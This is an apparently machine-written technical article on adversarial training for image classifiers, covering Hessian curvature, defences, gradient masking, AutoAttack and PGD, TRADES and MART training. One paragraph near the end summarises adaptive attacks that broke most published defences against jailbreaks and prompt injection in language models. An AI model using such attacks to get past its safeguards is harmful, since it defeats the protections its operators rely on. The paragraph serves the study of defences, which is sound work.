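# Adversarial training and the Hessian spectrum of neural networks

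## Adversarial examples, robust training and two kinds of curvature

Adversarial training trains a neural network to withstand small, deliberate changes to its inputs. At each step, an algorithm searches for input changes that worsen the network's predictions, and the network then learns from the altered inputs with their original labels. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Adversarial training also changes the curvature of the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Curvature is how strongly the loss bends as the network's weights or inputs move away from their current values. Researchers measure it with the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives whose eigenvalues form its spectrum.

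### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make the network misclassify each one. They found such a change for every image and every network they studied, and it was usually hard to see. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. One small network for handwritten digits misclassified every training image after a tailored change with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, but made no errors when the images were changed by random noise of size 0.1.

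Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this using a linear unit, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε, moves the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a digit image of 784 pixels, with weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the output shifts by 7.84, although no pixel has moved by more than 0.1. If the signs of the changes were random, the contributions would mostly cancel and the shift would typically be about 0.28. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. They changed the classification of an image by GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest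 step that an 8-bit image file can record.

The budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, which uses L∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. RobustBench also has an L2 track for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.5.

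The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different attacks. An image has 3,072 coordinates, so an L∞ attacker who moves each one by 8/255 makes a change of Euclidean length 1.74, about three and a half times the L2 budget. An L2 attacker can move a single coordinate by 0.5, about sixteen times the L∞ limit. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a model that resists one attacker may still fail against the other.

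Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and "black-box" if the attacker has little or no knowledge of it, except perhaps its answers to queries. In a white-box attack on a network, the attacker can compute how the loss changes with every pixel. Few real attackers have such access, but testers assume it because they want to measure the worst case. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that its CIFAR-10 model was 46% accurate against the strongest white-box attacks tested and more than 64% accurate against black-box ones.

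### The min-max objective

Write ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on an input x with correct label y. Ordinary training minimises the clean loss, the average over N unaltered training inputs:

L₀(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Adversarial training minimises the adversarial loss, in which an attacker first replaces each input by the worst one within the budget:

L_ε(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

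Minimising L_ε over θ is therefore a min-max problem, in which the inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. Mądry and colleagues made this formulation central to the field, though optimising against the worst case is a much older idea in statistics. The adversarial loss is never smaller than the clean loss of the same network, because a change of zero is always within the budget, and increasing the budget never lowers it.

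For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. With labels +1 and −1, the margin is the label times the weighted sum of the inputs, and a positive margin means a correct answer. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), and the best L∞ attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For example, with weights 2 and −1 and the input (0.5, 0.2) labelled +1, the margin is 0.8 and the clean loss is 0.37. An attack with ε = 0.1 cuts the margin to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.47. With ε = 0.3, the margin falls to −0.1, so the answer is wrong, and the loss rises to 0.74. Goodfellow and colleagues ran this attack with ε = 0.25 on a logistic classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99%.

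No such formula exists for a deep network. Common attacks increase the loss by following its gradient with respect to the input, and they may stop short of the maximum. The measured adversarial loss is therefore a lower bound on the true one. If the true maximum is small for some input, no allowed change to that input can fool the network, and this guarantee is much of the appeal of the min-max formulation. A small loss under one particular attack does not provide this guarantee.

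Each of the two losses has a corresponding accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at the L∞ budget of 8/255. The best model with no defence has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

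### Gradient, Hessian and spectrum

Fix the training data, and the loss becomes a surface over the space of weights. If the network has p weights, the gradient g is the list of its p slopes. The Hessian H is a table of p rows and p columns. Its entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j, that is, the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. Together they describe the loss after a small step v:

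L(θ + v) ≈ L(θ) + g·v + ½ vᵀHv

At a stationary point, such as the bottom of a valley, the gradient is zero and only the last term remains. An eigenvector of H is a direction u, here of length 1, that H only scales: Hu = λu. The scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. A step of length r along u makes the last term ½r²uᵀHu = λr²/2, which is the change in loss at a stationary point. The loss rises on both sides if λ is positive and falls on both sides if λ is negative.

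Suppose a network has two weights, and its Hessian has 26 in both diagonal entries and 24 in both off-diagonal entries. The eigenvalues are 50, for moving both weights by equal amounts in the same direction, and 2, for moving them by equal amounts in opposite directions. A step of length 0.1 adds 0.25 to the loss along the first direction and 0.01 along the second. Someone who moved only one weight at a time would measure a curvature of 26 for each and miss this difference.

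Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian, here 50, and determines how much the loss rises after a small step in the worst direction. The trace is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues, here 52. A small step of length r in a random direction raises the loss by an average of r² times the trace, divided by 2p, where p is the number of weights. With r = 0.1 and p = 2, the average rise is 0.13.

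In a large network, sharpness and the trace can change by very different amounts. According to the literature review in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026), most published measurements show a bulk of eigenvalues and a few large outliers. If a network has a million weights, with one eigenvalue of 50 and all the others at 0.001, the trace is about 1,050, nearly all of it from the bulk. Halving the outlier would reduce sharpness by 50% but the trace by only about 2%. Two studies of that network could therefore correctly report very different amounts of flattening if one measured sharpness and the other measured the trace.

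A flat minimum is a trained solution around which the loss rises slowly when the weights change. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) point out in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* that the term has no agreed numerical definition. Studies that use it may mean low sharpness, a small trace or something else. The measured value also depends on the data. In the same paper, one CIFAR-10 network had a sharpness of 0.64 on the training images and 32.78 on the test images, with the same weights.

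### Curvature in the weights and curvature in the input

The loss ℓ(θ; x, y) depends on both the weights and the input, so its curvature can be measured with respect to either. The weight Hessian contains the second derivatives with respect to the weights, averaged over a whole data set. Flat minima are defined by this kind of curvature. The input Hessian contains the second derivatives with respect to a single input while the weights stay fixed. Each CIFAR-10 image has its own input Hessian, with 3,072 rows and columns. This is the relevant matrix for adversarial examples, because an attacker changes the image and not the weights.

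The smallest model with both kinds of curvature multiplies a single input x by a single weight θ and has loss (θx − y)². The second derivative of the loss is 2x² with respect to θ and 2θ² with respect to x. With θ = 3 and x = 0.5, these are 0.5 and 18, so the loss has low curvature in the weight and high curvature in the input. The table adds two other cases, in each of which the model fits the target y exactly.

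| Input x | Weight θ | Target y | Weight curvature 2x² | Input curvature 2θ² | Loss after x moves by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 18 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |

The models in the top two rows have the same weight curvature, but the same attack does 900 times as much damage to one as to the other. The model in the bottom row has by far the sharpest minimum, but it withstands the attack better than the model in the top row.

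Yao and colleagues use a least-squares problem of this kind to warn that the weight Hessian does not, in general, determine how robust a model is to changes in its input. Weight and input curvature can also move in opposite directions in real networks. When they raised the batch size (the number of images behind each weight update) from 32 to 512 for one CIFAR-10 architecture, sharpness on the training images rose from 0.97 to 16.88, while the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian fell from 3.43 to 1.97. Despite the lower input curvature, accuracy on attacked test images fell from 31% to 13%.

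Part of the reason may be that curvature is only one term of the expansion. Training drives the gradient in the weights towards zero, but the gradient in the input need not vanish. If the target in the table's top row is changed to y = 1, the model no longer fits exactly, and moving x by 0.1 adds 0.39 to the loss, of which 0.30 comes from the slope and 0.09 from the curvature. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, the slope accounts for nearly all of the increase in loss. But Yao and colleagues found that the size of the input gradient did not track robustness across their networks either, and they suggested that unstable decision boundaries might be the cause.

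Adversarial training complicates the weight Hessian because there are now two loss surfaces to measure, the clean and the adversarial. The clean loss is usually smooth enough to have second derivatives almost everywhere. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that the adversarial loss has kinks at weights where the worst input jumps from one place to another. In the table's top row, with a budget of 0.1, the inputs 0.4 and 0.6 are equally bad for θ = 3. If θ rises a little, 0.6 becomes the worse of the two, and if it falls, 0.4 does. The adversarial loss therefore forms a V at θ = 3, with a slope of −0.24 to the left and 0.36 to the right. This point is also the minimum over all θ, so the adversarial loss has no Hessian at the exact solution of the min-max problem.

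The usual solution is to generate the adversarial examples, hold them fixed, and differentiate the loss twice as if they were ordinary data. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, define sharpness in adversarial training this way, and their definition reduces to the ordinary one when the attack budget is zero. They say they do this to save computation, since the alternative is to differentiate through the attack itself. Holding the examples fixed ignores how the attack would change with the weights. At θ = 3, the second derivative is 0.72 if the attack happened to return 0.6 and 0.32 if it returned 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the clean loss. Sharpness figures from two papers are comparable only if both measured the same loss on the same kind of data.

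The effect of adversarial training on the spectrum must be examined separately for each of the two Hessians. Published results conflict even for the weight Hessian. Yao and colleagues report smaller eigenvalues after robust training, while Liu and colleagues report sharper minima as the perturbation budget grows. A separate question is whether any such change explains why the trained models resist attack, or why they lose accuracy on clean images.

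## Choosing a defence and testing whether it holds

An attack may miss the worst input, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Many defences from the 2010s lost most of their claimed robustness under stronger attacks. A defence can also make the loss look very flat around an image without making the model robust, so low measured curvature is not enough to show that a defence works.

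### Defences that rest on experiment

Adversarial training has held up best, although it comes with no proof of robustness. Its protection depends on the attack used in training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that training only on L∞ examples gives limited robustness in other norms. A ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes to every weight update, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. The model also usually loses some accuracy on clean inputs. But the results have lasted. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy under attack for their CIFAR-10 model in 2017, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% a year later, and a RobustBench leaderboard published around late 2020 lists 44.04% under a stronger set of attacks.

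Gradient and curvature penalties are an alternative that takes less computation. They add a term to the training loss that discourages the loss from sloping steeply or curving strongly with respect to the input, which requires some extra derivatives per update. A low slope at the training images guarantees nothing about the rest of the allowed region, and results vary widely. On the same RobustBench leaderboard, a small network trained with a curvature penalty has a robust accuracy of 38.50%, and a larger one trained to keep the loss nearly linear around each image has 52.81%, well above the model of Mądry and colleagues. Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, which trains the input gradient to resemble a natural image, has 0.26%.

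Detection leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a test that rejects suspicious inputs, though the test also rejects some clean images. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an input that fools both it and the classifier, and this has usually worked. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017, and *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) introduced an attack designed to fool both.

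Input transformation changes the image before the classifier sees it, for example by compressing or denoising it. Purification is a more ambitious version that uses a generative model to bring the image closer to the natural images it has learned. A diffusion model does this by adding noise and then removing it over many passes through a network. The owner can keep an existing classifier, but every prediction becomes slower, and the purifier may leave the attacker's change in place or remove evidence for the right class.

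Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, is a clear example of a defence that looks strong but fails. It trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network produces. During training, both networks divide their output scores by a "temperature", say 100, before converting them to probabilities. The second network skips this division after training. To be 99% confident during training, it must score the right class about 500 points above the next-highest class. Without the division, that gap gives the next-highest class a probability of about e^(−500), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so the gradient gives an attacker no direction in which to change the input. The computed input Hessian is also zero, which a researcher could mistake for extreme flatness. Distillation requires only one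 extra training run, but it doesn't remove the adversarial examples, which Carlini and Wagner found with attacks that worked on the scores directly.

### Gradient masking and the 2018 audit

Distillation is a form of gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, staying within the perturbation budget and attacker knowledge that each original paper had assumed.

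Four of the seven defences ended at 0% accuracy, and two at 5% and 9%. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55%. It replaces a digit image with the nearest one a generative model can produce. Where a paper combined its defence with adversarial training, these figures are for the defence alone. The two defences that did not mask gradients were forms of adversarial training.

The testers overcame each kind of masking by recovering a usable gradient. Some defences contained a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Since the processed image still resembled the original, the testers could compute the gradient as though the step had changed nothing. Other defences drew random numbers at every prediction, which made a single gradient mostly noise, so the testers averaged the gradient over many draws. Purifiers that ran a long loop produced gradients that vanished or exploded, so the testers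 avoided the loop by searching over a different set of variables.

A test of this kind, built around the particular defence, is called an adaptive evaluation. It is necessary because the defender has to commit to a model first, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. A test by someone who does not know how the model works may only measure the tester's unfamiliarity with it. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack refutes a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can work. Carlini and others published a checklist for adaptive evaluations in 2019. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it asks for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks, and a check that each attack has converged.

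### Certified methods

A certificate proves that no change to a given image within the budget alters the model's prediction. The share of test images with correct, certified predictions is a lower bound on the model's robust accuracy, and no attack in the same norm and budget can reduce it.

Interval bounds track the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network can take as the image changes within the budget. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case, no change within the budget can alter the prediction. The calculation is fast but pessimistic, because it treats the units as independent. Suppose two units both output x, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but if x can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This overestimate grows with depth, so the method needs networks trained to keep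 the bounds tight.

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of the top class on a noisy copy, and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no change with an L2 length below R can alter the smoothed answer, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

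and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32.

These probabilities have to be estimated from many predictions, so the certificate is statistical. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires p_A to be at least 0.977 if the runner-up takes all the remaining probability. Establishing that p_A is this high with 99.9% confidence takes 301 noisy copies, even if they all get the same answer. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to classify. The radius also applies to a particular norm. An L2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover the L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

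Liu and colleagues judged in 2020 that methods for training provably robust models applied only to certain networks, needed much more computation or were unstable, and that they reduced clean accuracy more than adversarial training did. Newer results still show a gap in accuracy. *LipShiFT* (2025) studies networks designed to limit how fast the output can change with the input. An earlier model of this type in its comparison has a clean accuracy of 78.5% on CIFAR-10, and 71.3% under attack at a budget of 36/255, or 0.14. Bunzel reports that the best model on RobustBench's L2 track, which has no certificate, has a clean accuracy of 95.51%, and 87.28% under attack at a budget more than three times as large.

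### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Few authors attack their own defence as hard as a rival would. Croce and Hein therefore published AutoAttack in 2020, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. An image counts as robust only if all four fail:

- Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- Auto-PGD aimed at specific wrong classes, with a loss that stays the same if the network multiplies all its scores by a constant. Inflated scores of the kind that distillation produces therefore do not blunt it.
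- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs and needs no gradient.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that Croce and Hein ran their set of attacks on more than 50 published models and often found that robust accuracy had been overstated by more than ten percentage points.

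RobustBench applies AutoAttack to submitted models and records each model's clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, architecture, place and year of publication, and any extra training data. According to the RobustBench website, adaptive evaluations are valuable but take too long and cannot be standardised. The project instead restricts entries to models that a standard attack can test fairly. It excludes models whose input gradients are zero, that make random choices at prediction time, or that run an optimisation loop for each input. The project's documentation, in a copy hosted by Ecosyste.ms, allows an exception for defences with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing.

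AutoAttack also flags results that look unreliable, and *RobustBench*, the benchmark's paper, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially on flagged models. If another test finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did, the leaderboard uses the lower figure. For example, the 52.81% quoted above for local linearity comes from the defence's own paper because AutoAttack's figure was higher, at 52.84%.

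### Signs of a false result

A reader can often spot gradient masking from a results table alone. Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms. A one-step attack beats an iterative one, or a black-box attack beats a white-box one, even though the stronger attacker could always copy the weaker. A larger perturbation budget does not make an attack more successful, or an unlimited budget leaves robust accuracy above zero. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack found none.

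The following figures are invented. They describe two CIFAR-10 models under L∞ attacks.

| Test | Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 91% | 85% |
| FGSM, one step | 8/255 | 48% | 58% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 8/255 | 67% | 51% |
| Black-box attack | 8/255 | 39% | 56% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 16/255 | 66% | 24% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 128/255 | 64% | 0% |

Reporting only PGD at 8/255 would be misleading. Model A is 16 points ahead on that test, but FGSM and the black-box attack both lower its accuracy more than PGD does, so PGD must be getting stuck. Doubling the budget lowers A's accuracy by only one point. The last row cannot be a true robust accuracy, because an attacker with a budget of 128/255 can turn every image the same uniform grey. A deterministic model would then give every image the same label and be right on at most 10% of a test set with ten equal classes.

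Model A's robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most 39%, and probably well below that, since no attack in the table has used its gradients properly. The next step is to design an attack around whatever A does to its gradients. Model B shows none of the symptoms of masking, so 51% is a credible upper bound, though not a proven value, because masking can occur without them.

### The best current scores

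Bunzel's survey of July 2026 gives the record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 75.28%, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. On ImageNet at 4/255, the survey's leading model has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy. However, the newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and papers not listed there report higher robust accuracy on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under L∞ AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% under AutoAttack, but its abstract does not state the budget, so this figure cannot be ranked against the others.

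Both leaderboard records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which added an operator to models that others had already trained adversarially. The operator replaces values near a feature's average with the average itself. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. Amini and colleagues insert the operator after training because its gradient is zero in that range. A zero gradient over the most common feature values may also cause masking. Square Attack is a partial check, since it needs no gradient, but the gain of 1.57 points is small enough that an attack tailored to the operator might remove it.

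The 73.71% model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which also estimated how far larger models and more data could raise the score. The fitted curves level off below 100%. People also misclassified many of the attacked images that the model got wrong. Some changes within 8/255 apparently destroy the evidence for the correct class, so part of the remaining error is a fault of the benchmark. Pan, Tang and colleagues, in *Rethinking RobustBench*, ask whether synthetic training images that closely resemble the test set have inflated the scores of recent top-ranked models.

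### Recent work on evaluation

AutoAttack is still the standard test, and recent papers mostly point out what it can miss. *Auto-ART* describes an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The attack exploits imbalanced gradients, where one term of the loss dominates the gradient and steers the attack in a poor direction. Diffusion purifiers need their own tests because they are random. The same review cites DiffHammer, a framework for evaluating several kinds of these purifiers.

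The attack settings also affect measured accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the attack from 100 steps to 40 to save computation, and its accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench. A gap that small is harmless in most comparisons, but it is a third of the gain that put MeanSparse in first place.

Testing at a single budget is a larger risk. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that it can make a failed attack look like real robustness, and it may also hide how fragile a training method is. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared training methods that need little compute on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. At 8/255, the one-step method R-FGSM and a two-step PGD method had nearly the same accuracy, 43.17% and 42.97%. At 12/255, the two-step method still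 had 28.63%, while R-FGSM had 0.00%.

Language models have no agreed perturbation budget, because attackers can change words or write entirely new prompts, and no norm defines which prompts are close to the original. Testers instead measure how often an attack obtains a forbidden answer or action within a limited number of attempts. A low success rate for a fixed list of known prompts is weak evidence of robustness, for the same reason that surviving FGSM is weak evidence in an image classifier. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in the material a model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against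 most of the defences.

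## Running adversarial training

The result of adversarial training is sensitive to settings that matter much less in ordinary training, such as when to stop.

### One training step

Each training step has four parts:

1. Load a batch of images with their labels.
2. Search for a change to each image, within the budget, that raises the current model's loss.
3. Compute the average loss on the changed images, using the original labels.
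4. Differentiate that loss with respect to the weights, treating the changed images as fixed data, and update the weights.

The search has to start again at every step, because each update changes which perturbations work. The simplest search is FGSM, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ; x, y))

The sign function turns each coordinate of the input gradient into +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full budget. This is the best L∞ attack if the loss rises in a straight line. PGD, projected gradient descent, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

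xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ; xᵗ, y)) )

The projection Π replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. Training usually starts the search at a random point in the region.

The linear classifier from the first section, with weights 2 and −1, can illustrate PGD on a two-pixel input. The clean input is (0.5, 0.2) with label +1, and ε = 0.1, so the first pixel may range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3. Suppose the random start is (0.42, 0.25) and α = 0.04. The margin there is 0.59, the loss is 0.441, and the input gradient is (−0.713, 0.357). The gradient's signs are −1 and +1, so the step leads to (0.38, 0.29). The first pixel is now below its allowed range, so the projection returns it to 0.40, and the loss at (0.40, 0.29) is 0.470. A second step, again with projection, reaches the corner (0.40, 0.30), where the loss is 0.474, the maximum over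 the allowed inputs.

FGSM would have reached that corner from the clean image in one step, because the model is linear. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, so PGD recomputes it at each step.

Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. With an L∞ budget, clipping each pixel first to the budget and then to this range gives the nearest allowed image. An L2 attack usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total change if it exceeds the budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that, for L2, shrinking and then clipping always gives an allowed image, but not always the nearest one.

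### Danskin's theorem

The worst input depends on the weights, yet the fourth part of the step treats it as fixed. The justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in 1967. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one image after a change δ, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over all allowed δ. If g has a continuous gradient in θ and a single change δ* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

A small change in the weights may shift δ*, but the shift has no first-order effect on the loss. If δ* lies inside the allowed region, the loss has zero gradient with respect to δ there. If δ* lies on the boundary, it either does not move or moves along the boundary in a direction in which the loss has zero slope.

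The one-weight model with loss (θx − y)² can serve as a check. With θ = 3, x = 0.5, y = 1 and a perturbation budget of 0.1, the worst input is 0.6 and the adversarial loss is 0.64. With the input held at 0.6, the slope of the loss with respect to θ is 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. If θ rises to 3.01, the worst input is still 0.6 and the adversarial loss rises by about 0.0096, which matches 0.96 × 0.01.

The formula fails when several inputs tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues claimed that a step against the gradient at any one of them would still lower the adversarial loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample that holds at any learning rate (the size of the weight updates). Mądry and colleagues had shown that the adversarial loss rises along such a gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite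 direction, but at a kink the loss can rise in both directions.

Suppose two adversarial examples tie for the highest loss, and their weight gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A small step against the first gradient lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second at a rate of 1, so the maximum goes up. Moving in the direction (0, −1) lowers both. Latorre and colleagues propose a method that looks for such a direction by collecting several adversarial examples per image and finding the best weighted combination of their gradients, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. On CIFAR-10, this method raised robustness faster early in training. PGD training still did better on networks that combine batch normalisation with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

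An inexact search is a more common problem than a tie, since PGD rarely finds the true maximum in a deep network. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives an extreme case, in which the loss is the square of max(θx′, 0) and the attacker may choose any x′ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1 the worst input is x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and the weight gradient is 2. But the slope with respect to x′ is zero at x′ = 0, so a search that starts there never moves. It returns a loss and a weight gradient of 0, and training stops although the model is not robust.

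Mądry and colleagues answered this worry by arguing that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the theorem still applies to an attacker confined to that region. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The searches ended far apart but at very similar losses, with no outliers. This is good evidence that PGD estimates the adversarial loss well, but weaker evidence that it estimates the weight gradient well, because two inputs with the same loss can have different gradients.

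Adversarial training may never converge, even if the search for adversarial examples is perfect. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that this can happen even for a linear classifier when the attacker and the trainer take turns making their best responses. In practice the trainer takes small steps instead, and Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily.

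### PGD training, TRADES and MART

PGD training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, minimises the cross-entropy loss on PGD examples alone. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The PGD-trained network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same network trained on FGSM examples had 90.3% accuracy on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. It had overfitted to the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces.

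TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), keeps the clean loss and adds a penalty for predictions that change under attack:

(1/N) Σᵢ [ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + β · max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(xᵢ) ‖ p(xᵢ + δᵢ) ) ]

Here p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the second list is from the first, with zero meaning they agree. As Wang and Liu (2025) summarise the reasoning in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, a model fails under attack either because it already misclassifies the clean image or because the image lies close enough to the decision boundary for the attack to cross it. The clean loss addresses the first cause and the KL term the second. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms, and the theory behind it concerns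 the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *SORA* (2026) follows the original recommendation for CIFAR-10, β = 6, with a ten-step PGD search that maximises the KL term instead of the cross-entropy. The search needs a random start because the gradient of the KL term is zero at the clean image.

If an attack on an image with two possible classes lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6, PGD training uses only the 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.51. TRADES adds the clean loss of 0.11 to six times the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions, which is 0.226, for a total of 1.46. If the model had given the correct class a probability of 0.6 both with and without the attack, the loss would have been 0.51 under both methods.

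MART, from 2020, gives extra weight to images that the model gets wrong before any attack. For a PGD example x′, its loss is

−ln p_y(x′) − ln(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′)) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · (1 − p_y(x))

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and the second penalizes the probability of the most likely wrong class. The last factor is 0.1 when the correct class of the clean image has probability 0.9, and 0.8 when it has probability 0.2. The KL term therefore acts mainly on images that the model misclassifies or barely gets right.

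*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) compares all three objectives on one network, a vision transformer with 85 million weights, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Objective | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.04% | 43.60% | 41.16% |
| TRADES | 86.24% | 42.88% | 41.38% |
| MART | 75.91% | 48.73% | 44.73% |

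TRADES and PGD training perform nearly the same. MART is 3.6 points more accurate than PGD training under AutoAttack but 9 points less accurate on clean data. Its lead is 5.1 points under the PGD attack alone, so a comparison without AutoAttack would have overstated its gain in robustness.

Newer variants mostly add terms to these losses. Wang and Liu, for example, add a penalty when a model's outputs change unevenly along the line from the clean image to the adversarial one. They prove that an ideal solution would have no curvature along that line.

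### What the attack costs

The compute a method needs depends mainly on how often it runs the network. In the table below, one pass is a forward and a backward run on one batch.

| Method | Passes per weight update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 |
| "Free" training | 1, but each batch is used several times in a row |
| One-step training with FGSM | 2 |
| PGD training, 7 steps | 8 |
| PGD training, 10 steps | 11 |
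| MART, 10 steps | 12 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 12, plus a forward run for the clean prediction |

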